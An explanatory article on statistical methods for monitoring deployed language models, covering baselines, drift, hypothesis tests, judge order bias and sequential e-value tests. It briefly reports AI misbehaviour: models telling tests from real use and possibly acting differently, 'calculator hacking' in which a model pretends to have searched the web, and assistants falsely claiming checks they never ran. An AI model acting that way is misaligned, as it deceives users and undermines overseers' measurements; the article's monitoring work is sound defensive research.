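# Statistical methods for detecting bias and correlation in the behaviour of an AI system over time

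## What does a statistical monitor of an AI system measure?

Statistical monitoring of an AI system means keeping a running numerical record of what the system does and testing that record for departures from an earlier period or a stated standard. Most of the systems monitored are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Companies run these models for months as chat assistants and coding agents, and in that time the model, its instructions, the hardware or the users may change. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant has begun to refuse more requests or invent more facts must distinguish such a change from the daily variation the record would show anyway.

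Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to detect when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed language models should be monitored in the same way. Practice lags behind the statistical methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gathers practitioners' views from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The open difficulties it lists include how to establish a baseline, how far a system may deviate before somebody acts, and how to detect drift at all.

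### From replies to scores

Statistical tests cannot be applied directly to text, so monitoring begins by computing a *score*, which is a number derived from one output or one internal state of the model. The simplest score is 1 if a reply shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the average of many such scores is the rate of that behaviour. Other possible scores are the length of a reply and the probability that the model gave to its first token.

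At scale, an AI model called a *judge* usually scores another model's outputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply of each conversation using fixed prompts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The measured rate for each kind was the share of replies flagged.

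The number of scored replies limits how rare a behaviour a monitor can detect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate this limit for 100,000 conversations. One flagged reply in that sample is a rate of 0.001%, but a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A smaller operator has far less data. Suppose an assistant gives 500 scored replies a day. A reply scores 1 if it claims a check that the assistant never made, and 5% of replies do so. On a day that nobody knows in advance, the rate rises to 7% and stays there. The example uses a fairly common behaviour because, at this volume, one with a rate of 0.003% would turn up only about once in 67 days. The scores from, say, the first two months form the *baseline*, the distribution that the operator compares later scores with.

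If the judge flags 22 replies on Monday and 31 on Tuesday although the system has not changed, the difference is *noise*, which averages out over enough replies. *Bias* is a systematic departure of the average score from a stated reference value, and it does not average out. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests on a finite set of tasks, where the noise is centred on zero and shrinks as the set grows, but an AI judge can bias the result. If the judge wrongly flags one innocent reply in a hundred, a true rate of 5% reads as 5.95%, and a million more replies would only make the estimate of 5.95% more precise. The system itself can also be biased. An assistant that should choose evenly between two equally good job applications but picks the first one 54% of the time has a bias of four percentage points.

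*Drift* is a lasting change in the distribution of scores. The jump from 5% to 7% is sudden drift, while a gradual rise of a tenth of a point a month would reach 7% in 20 months. *Correlation* means that scores move together. For example, sixty users might paste in the same prompt from social media on one afternoon, and the assistant might fail on nearly all of them. The day's failure count would rise sharply, but the sixty scores would hold little more information than one.

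### What an unchanged system looks like

At a steady 5%, the expected count is 25 flagged replies a day. If the replies are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9. On about 95 days in 100, the count will be between 16 and 34, so the measured rate will vary between 3.2% and 6.8% even though the true rate is constant. A week of 22, 31, 25, 18, 28, 24 and 33 would be ordinary. After the rise, the average is 35 and the standard deviation is 5.7, so about one day in five will still have 30 or fewer flagged replies.

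Hypothesis testing provides a way to decide despite this overlap. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing has changed, here that the rate is still 5%. The *p-value* of a day's count is the probability of a count at least that high if the null hypothesis is true; for 35 flagged replies it is 0.03. The operator fixes a *significance level* beforehand, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to models that can be reached only over the internet. Its null hypothesis is that two batches of responses come from the same distribution.

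A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the property under test has not changed. A *missed change* is a real change that triggers no alarm. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred, so the probability of missing that change is one minus the power. The example works out as follows for a crude rule that judges each day on its own.

| Alarm when the day's count reaches | Chance of a false alarm per day at 5% | Average wait between false alarms | Power per day at 7% |
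|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.6% | 6 days | 83% |
| 35 | 3.0% | 33 days | 52% |
| 40 | 0.27% | about a year | 21% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. More replies per day would reduce both, and so would adding up evidence over several days, as the standard methods for detecting a change at an unknown time do.

A p-value of 0.03 means that an unchanged system would produce a result at least this extreme 3% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is unchanged, which can be much higher. Suppose the assistant is in its 7% state on 100 days out of 10,000. About 52 of those days bring 35 or more flagged replies, but so do about 300 of the 9,900 ordinary days, so about six in seven alarms are false. An operator who checks every day for a month has a 60% chance of seeing at least one such count even if the system does not change.

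### Why the same model gives different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature governs how often the software strays from the likeliest token, and at ordinary settings the same question can bring a flagged reply at noon and a clean one at five past. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the particular questions that happen to be in the sample. The two add up exactly:

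total variance = variance of the average score from question to question + average variance of the score within a question

Data noise exists even for a model that always answers the same way. Wang gives the example of a model that knows the answers to half of all the true-or-false questions an examiner might ask. The number it gets right on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so if it gets 50 right and another model gets 52, the difference does not show that the other model is better.

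An operator cannot tell from the daily counts of the 5% assistant whether every prompt carries a 5% risk or one prompt in twenty triggers the behaviour every time and the others never do. With a fresh random set of prompts each day, the standard deviation is 4.9 in both cases. The operator can tell them apart only by running one day's 500 prompts again. The count then varies about as much as before in the first case and stays the same in the second. When Wang compared pairs of models on shared questions, prediction noise (the variation between answers to the same question) was typically larger than the variation between questions, so asking each question several times can increase statistical power considerably.

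Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not quite eliminate prediction noise, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

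Other people's requests can affect a model's output because a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor splits up its sums differently for inputs of different sizes. The resulting small discrepancies pass from layer to layer and occasionally change the choice between two nearly equal tokens, after which the text diverges. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the route can also depend on what else is in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025). In an article for Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He attributes the variation in output mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

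The size of the effect depends on what one scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions, on four kinds of processor. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Nearly all the change was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, where other tokens were also plausible, and it grew with the batch size. The type of processor made little difference.

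Such near-ties have more chances to change the result when answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

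Chauvin and colleagues saw the same effect from outside. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. In their experiments with random token choice, however, they judged that this randomness far outweighed the numerical effects. Rounding is therefore a minor source of variation when a monitor scores ordinary replies as 0 or 1, but it matters much more when the monitor reads the probabilities themselves.

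The mix of prompts can shift the average score as well as scatter the scores around it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked the use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones; individuals hardly changed their habits. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports a similar shift from look-ups towards polishing content in Microsoft's M365 Copilot between June and September 2025.

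Suppose the 5% assistant shows its unwanted behaviour in 2% of look-ups and 10% of everything else. The shift that Hicke and Tomlinson measured would raise its overall rate from 5.0% to 6.1%, more than half of the way to 7%, without any change to the model. Daily variation in the mix of prompts also makes high counts more common. If it gives the true rate a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard deviation of the daily count grows from 4.9 to about 7, and the count reaches 35 or more on roughly one day in eleven, instead of the one in 33 given by the simple calculation.

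### The record of a deployed system

Unlike a fixed benchmark, a deployed AI system has no set list of questions and no answer key. Xie describes each completed interaction as a triple, Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), consisting of the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback that follows from the user, a tool or the surroundings. The prompt may depend on everything that came before, since a user who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question. The response follows a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the history. The record is therefore a *dependent process*, and a test that treats its entries as independent draws from the same distribution is based on a false assumption.

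From each interaction the operator computes a score Zₜ for the property of interest. The monitor is then an *alarm time*:

τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) exceeds b

Here W is a statistic that combines the scores so far, and b is a threshold that the operator sets to limit false alarms under the baseline. In the simplest version, the scores follow one distribution before an unknown time κ and another from κ on. If the assistant in the example changes at the start of day 61, κ is reply number 30,001. An alarm before that reply is false, and the detection delay for a later alarm is τ − κ. Xie thinks a version in which the change affects the distribution of the next score given the past fits language models better. The article is an invited discussion that specifies what a monitor should look for, but it has no experiments to show how well any particular W would work on real traffic.

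Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each, and a benchmark would then give the wrong rate for a behaviour in real use, however many questions it contains.

Replaying real prompts gives more accurate predictions, but they can still be far off. The same researchers used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but measured 35.2 after release. Most of the error appears to come from differences between the replay set-up and the live system, and less of it from the choice of prompts.

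Live data has its own weaknesses. Correct labels for live replies often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive, as Rao and colleagues note, so the operator depends on a judge whose errors become part of the score. An operator who takes the first two months as the baseline may well also be measuring later weeks against an unsteady period. In the median category that Williams and colleagues tracked, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and its successor. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, make that comparison less clear.

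## How can a systematic bias be told from chance in one batch of outputs?

A bias is a departure from a reference, so a test for bias starts by specifying one. The reference may be a target, such as an even split for the assistant that chooses between job applications. It may also come from an earlier version of the system. For the assistant that claims to have run checks it never ran, the old rate of 5% is undesirable, but the operator can test whether the present rate is higher. The reference can also be a counterfactual, meaning the reply that the same system gives to the same prompt with one detail changed.

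Whether a result looks biased depends on what it is compared with. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of AI answers, marked A and B, in seven languages. Excluding ties, they preferred A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. An AI judge that picked A 60% of the time on those pairs would look biased compared with an even split, but not compared with the annotators. The A answers may have been better, or the annotators may have favoured whichever answer came first. It is impossible to tell which when each pair is shown in only one order.

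### Testing a rate against a known reference

Suppose the operator takes the 5% as known and finds a share p̂ of flagged replies among n independent ones. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

with p₀ = 0.05. The denominator is the *standard error*, the standard deviation that the measured rate would have from batch to batch if nothing had changed. For large n, z then follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. A two-sided test rejects the null hypothesis on either side, since the rate may have fallen as well as risen.

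To detect a rise to p₁ with 80% power, the rejection threshold must lie 1.96 standard errors above p₀ and 0.84 standard errors below p₁, because a normal variable exceeds −0.84 about 80% of the time. Equating the two expressions for the threshold gives

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For 5% and 7%, the numerator is 0.427 + 0.215 = 0.642. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 1,030 replies, which the assistant produces in two days. An unchanged system would have 51 or 52 flagged replies among them on average, and the test rejects at 66 or more, or at 37 or fewer.

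The formula squares the difference, so small changes take many replies to detect. A rise to 6% would take about 3,930 replies, or nearly eight days. The hiring assistant that picks the first application 54% of the time needs about 1,220 choices, even though four points is a larger difference than two, because a rate near one half varies more than a rate near zero.

An operator without a long baseline must estimate both rates, which takes about 2,210 replies from each version. Two months of earlier replies make most of this extra sampling unnecessary, because the standard error of a 5% rate is 0.13 percentage points when measured on 30,000 replies, compared with 0.68 for the new batch of 1,030.

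### Asking both versions the same questions

The calculation so far assumes that the new batch contains the same mix of prompts as the old one. The operator can drop that assumption by sending identical prompts to both versions and analysing the difference in score on each prompt. For scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive whenever the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Paired comparisons are old practice in other experimental sciences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the case for using them on language models, and much of the later work on evaluation statistics builds on that article. The saving comes from the covariance between the two versions' expected scores. Pairing therefore cancels the variance due to prompts but leaves the randomness of the answers.

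The benefit of testing both versions on the same prompts depends on whether the failures are concentrated in particular prompts. Suppose the old version always makes the false claim on 5% of prompts, and the new version makes it on those and on another 2% of all prompts. The versions then differ on 2% of prompts, always in the same direction, and about 390 prompts give 80% power. If every prompt instead carries the same risk, 5% under the old version and 7% under the new one, using the same prompts removes no variation, and the operator still needs about 2,210.

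Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness that remains after pairing. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. Without either method, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

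Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce answer noise, even though it takes less computation than asking each question repeatedly. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, then at temperature zero each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The answer noise has become variance between questions, which repetition cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

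A paired design can also hold the system fixed and change one attribute of the prompt. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, a 2026 study, swapped the order of two answers to test whether position explained a model's choices. The model had to choose between a wrong answer attributed to an AI and a correct one attributed to a physician. It kept the wrong answer in 70.7% of trials when that answer came first and in 68.5% when it came second, so a preference for the first position cannot be the cause. Tests for unequal treatment of groups swap names or other personal details in the same way.

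### Order bias in AI judges

Judges that compare two answers are easy to test for bias, because the same answer should win when the order is swapped. An analyst can show each pair in both orders and count how often the first slot wins both times and how often the second slot does. A judge that is merely erratic would produce the two results about equally often, so only an excess of one over the other is evidence of bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports erratic behaviour in two judges, which changed some of their verdicts on identical input at temperature zero.

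Mikhailov and colleagues ran 12 judges on 2,205 pairs in both orders. The table gives some of their averages over languages and criteria. The three columns do not add up to 100% because a verdict can also change to or from a tie.

| Judge | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
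| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

A *sign test* treats each double win as a coin toss between the slots. If the number of double wins is a for one slot and b for the other, then z = (a − b)/√(a + b). GPT-5's percentages, applied to 2,205 pairs, give about 135 double wins for the second slot and 22 for the first, so z is about 9. The bias is small, but chance is a very poor explanation for it.

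Bias is harder to tell from chance in small samples. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (p = 0.458). The paper treats this as an important difference between the judges, but the evidence is too weak for that. The counts differ by four questions. Even if the judges disagreed on those four and no others, all four disagreements would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

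Order bias also changes with the task. GPT-4o-mini leans towards the first slot in both of these studies, but it leaned towards the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of text summaries. Of the 329 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second slot both times in 273 and the first slot both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 of its 908 order-dependent comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on chat answers, and there Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for one slot departed from 50% by only 4.1 percentage points. An operator should therefore measure the bias on the prompts and material that the monitor will use, and not rely on a published figure.

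Norman and colleagues measured departures ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable judges, with reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so repeating their verdicts would not have exposed the bias.

Newer judges can be less sensitive to order. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues presented 1,850 pairs in both orders. JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without any text, changed its choice on 95, and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the study. The pairs that flip tend to be ones on which the verdict was unreliable anyway. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs that survived a swap and 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped.

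The usual remedy for a judge's preference for one slot is to judge every pair in both orders and average. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this removes the preference but also hides part of the difference in quality. One judge in the paper picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, so averaging scores nearly every pair as a draw, regardless of the answers' quality. Let D be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. Averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to small quality differences by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. The paper recommends keeping the order in the data and estimating its effect as a separate term.

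### Why paraphrases count for less than new questions

An operator short of test questions may ask each one in ten wordings. The ten replies are not independent, because a question that is hard or likely to draw a biased reply in one wording is usually so in the others. If the set happens to contain too many questions likely to draw a biased reply, each of them counts ten times in the measured rate.

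The cost follows from the variance of a sum. Take k questions with m replies each, so that n = km. Every score has variance σ², any two scores from the same question have correlation r, and scores from different questions are independent. The total for one question then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

Adding up k such totals and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

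The bracketed term is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information. The effective sample size equals n when r = 0 and falls to the number of questions when r = 1, however often the operator asks each one.

Miller measured the effect on real evaluations. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Since the ratio is the square root of the design effect, the MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28.

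If the replies to ten paraphrases of one question are as alike as the replies to ten translations (r = 0.28), the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.28, or about 3.5. A batch of 1,030 replies to 103 questions would then hold as much information as about 290 independent replies, and the operator would need about 3,630 replies to 363 questions to regain the original power. Adding more wordings of the same questions would hardly help, because at r = 0.28 the replies to one question can't hold more information than 1/0.28, or about 3.6, independent replies. An analyst who ignored the clusters would reject a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

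Real clusters differ in size and correlation, so Miller computes the correction directly from the scores:

SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different replies i and j to the same question, and s̄ is the overall average. In a paired comparison of two versions, the differences between their scores replace the scores themselves.

The correction can be applied to GPT-5's order bias. The 2,205 pairs came from 243 instructions, counting each translation separately, or about nine pairs per instruction. If each group of nine counted as a single pair, z would fall from 9 to 3, which is still significant.

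Resampling whole questions, a form of the *bootstrap*, gives the same protection without a formula. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each one drawn, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true value in 95% of studies if the procedure is sound. Li and colleagues applied this method to their 1,850 pairs. Wang does not account for clustering, so those estimates are best suited to sets of unrelated questions.

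The choice of unit to resample also determines how widely the conclusion applies. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. The model accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Resampling whole batches gave an interval of 3.9 to 8.9 points for this 6.4-point gap. The interval accounts for other orderings of these 30 proposals, but not for how the gap might differ with other proposals.

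### Errors that all the scores share

Clustered standard errors leave out a judge's leniency, which affects every question alike. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of an evaluation's average among test items, judges, prompt wordings and their combinations. On 141 responses to the AILuminate safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that include these sources of variance.

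Collecting more data can make the usual interval less trustworthy. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Messing built 95% intervals, each from one judge and one prompt wording. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because added matches narrowed each interval around the average for its one judge and wording.

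An operator needs the full correction to report that 5% of replies contain a false claim, but may not need it to report that the rate rose by two points. If the judge and its prompt stay the same, a constant leniency affects both periods and largely cancels in the difference. Messing's intervals also allow for how other judges might have scored the replies, so they are too wide when only a fixed panel of judges matters.

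### Shuffled labels and null tests

The normal approximation behind z is poor for rare behaviours and small batches, but a *permutation test* does not need it. If two versions behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" on their replies to a prompt are arbitrary. The scores are then *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. The analyst swaps the labels at random within each prompt, recomputes the difference between versions and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

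In the earlier paired example, 390 prompts would include about eight on which the versions differ. If the new version does worse on all eight, only two of the 256 possible ways to assign the version labels give a result as extreme, so p = 2/256, or 0.008. When the prompts include paraphrases, the analyst must swap the labels for all the replies to a question together, because shuffling them one by one would wrongly treat the replies as independent.

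A *null test* checks the whole procedure by comparing an unchanged system with itself. At the 5% level, about one such comparison in twenty should reject the hypothesis of no difference, and a higher share suggests that the standard errors are too small. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found 2 rejections in 40, exactly the expected number. Forty comparisons are few, so a procedure with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still produce two or fewer rejections about one time in twenty. A null test also includes only the noise that varies between its runs, so two runs on one server in one afternoon leave out any variation between servers or days.

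### How large a change could remain hidden?

Suppose the judge flags 57 of 1,030 replies, or 5.5%. The p-value against a rate of 5% is 0.43, so the test does not reject the 5% rate. This does not show that the rate is unchanged, since a test on ten replies would almost never reject either.

In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the rate has moved by at least some margin, which the operator fixes in advance, rather than that it has not moved. The analyst runs one test against a rise of that size and another against a fall, each at the 5% level, and must reject both. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. Here the interval runs from 4.4% to 6.7%, so the batch rules out a change of two points but not a change of one, and the rate could still have risen by up to 1.7 points. To show with 80% power that an unchanged rate lies within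 one point of 5%, the operator would need about 4,070 replies.

For GPT-4.1-mini, which favoured the first answer in 17 of 29 cases, the same calculation gives a 90% interval of 44% to 74%. The result of "no significant bias" is therefore compatible with a stronger first-answer preference than GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of 72%, which the same study classed as significant.

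## How can results be checked continuously without multiplying false alarms?

A test on a single batch keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if the operator fixes the number of replies in advance and tests once. Suppose the company updates the assistant, and the operator wants to know whether more than 5% of replies now contain a false claim. Waiting two days to collect a planned 1,030 replies and then testing once would keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Testing every evening and stopping at the first significant result would raise it.

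### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

Each evening the operator pools all the replies since the update and computes z again. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how often such a series of equally spaced tests rejects a true null hypothesis at least once. The last column gives the stricter significance level for each test that brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%.

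| Number of looks | Chance of a false rejection, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The error rate reaches 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000. It grows more slowly than it would for tests on separate data, where ten looks would already give 40%, because each evening's total contains all the earlier replies. But it keeps growing, because the correlation between z after n replies and z after m replies is √(n/m) for n < m, so a hundredfold increase in the data leaves a correlation of only 0.1. The new z is then almost independent of the old one and has another 5% chance of falling outside ±1.96. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the error rate reaches 100% if sampling can continue indefinitely.

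Simulations match the table. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 37.6% with 100 unadjusted looks. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulates an analyst who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops when it lies above zero. The analyst was wrong in 16.4% of 10,000 runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look.

People who check their results and then collect more data seldom think of it as cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a psychologist who tested about 25 subjects, checked the result, then added 10, 7 and 5 more, and thought of this as saving money. Xie sees the same problem when people prompt a language model repeatedly or use only some of its outputs.

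### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test designed to be checked after every observation. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two specific hypotheses, here a rate of 5% and a rate of 7%. It tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the replies so far if the rate is 7%, divided by their probability if the rate is 5%. Each flagged reply multiplies the ratio by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, and each clean reply multiplies it by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.979. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the test accepts the 7% rate when the ratio reaches 16 and the 5% rate when it falls to 0.21.

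The upper threshold limits false alarms because every record that ends there is at least 16 times as probable at a rate of 7% as at 5%. If such records have a total probability of 80% at the higher rate, their total probability at the lower rate is at most 80%/16 = 5%. The lower threshold limits missed changes in the same way.

The test takes about 400 replies on average if the rate is still 5% and about 510 if it is 7%, according to Wald's approximations. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size and the same two error rates needs about 820. The sequential test needs fewer on average because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

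With independent scores, the test ends with probability one. Even at a true rate of 5.95%, where the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, it takes about 600 replies on average, though some runs are much longer. Factories used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because the test can run forever when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, but this overstates the problem.

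### Testing by betting

An operator who plans to monitor the assistant for as long as it runs doesn't need the lower threshold, because a decision in favour of 5% would not end the monitoring. Without the lower threshold, a system at 7% is certain to reach the upper one eventually. The total probability in the argument above is then 100% instead of 80%, so the upper threshold for a 5% error rate becomes 1/0.05 = 20.

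The result is easiest to understand as a game. The operator starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each reply, that the reply will contain a false claim. The money is multiplied by 1.4 if it does and by 0.979 if it does not. At a rate of 5% the bet is fair, since

0.05 × (0.07/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.93/0.95) = 0.07 + 0.93 = 1

If the rate is 5% or lower, no gambler can expect to profit from this game, so a large fortune is evidence that the rate is higher. The operator raises the alarm when the fortune reaches 20.

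A day with 25 flagged replies out of 500 multiplies the money by 0.18, and a day with 35 multiplies it by 6.6. Two days with 35 each would raise the money from 1 to 43, so the alarm would come during the second day.

An *e-value* is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The operator's money is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is an e-value whenever the operator stops. A test built on an e-process is *anytime-valid*, meaning its error guarantee holds however often the operator looks and whenever the operator stops. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace these ideas back most of a century, although the names are only a few years old. Dividing 1 by the largest sum the operator has held so far gives a p-value that stays valid under repeated looks.

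### Why the guarantee holds

The multiplier for each reply is 1 + λ(X − 0.05), where X is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for a clean one, and λ = 0.421 is the size of the bet. Let p be the probability, given everything so far, that the next reply is flagged. The expected multiplier is then 1 + λ(p − 0.05). If p is always at most 5%, this is never more than 1, so the expected money after the next reply is never more than the money now. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

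Now let the operator stop betting when the money reaches 20, or after n replies if that never happens. Leaving the game is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on, so the process remains a supermartingale and the expected final sum is at most 1. The final sum is at least 20 in the runs that reached 20, and it cannot be negative in the others. Therefore

20 × P(the money reaches 20 within n replies) ≤ expected final sum ≤ 1

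and the probability is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and it is known as *Ville's inequality*.

Here the true chance is about 4.5%, because the money usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. The chance is even lower over a limited period. The e-processes in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* had error rates of about 2% over 100 looks, with a nominal limit of 5%.

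The proof holds without independent replies, but only if p stays at or below 5% at every step. A burst of similar prompts that raises p above 5% for one afternoon breaks that condition, even if the long-run average remains 5%.

### Choosing the size of the bet

Any λ from 0 to 20 gives a valid test, but most choices give a weak one. The largest bet, λ = 20, multiplies the money by 20 for a flagged reply and by 0 for a clean one. At a true rate of 7%, it has the highest expected multiplier, 1.4 per reply, but the first clean reply loses all the money. Statisticians therefore maximise the expected logarithm of the multiplier, which determines how fast the money compounds. When the alternative is a single known rate, the likelihood ratio is the best bet by this measure.

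The average time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show this for likelihood ratios in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. At 7% the growth rate is 0.0038 per reply and ln 20 is 3.0, so an alarm takes about 800 replies on average. A rise to 10% would trigger the alarm after about 210 replies, less than half a day.

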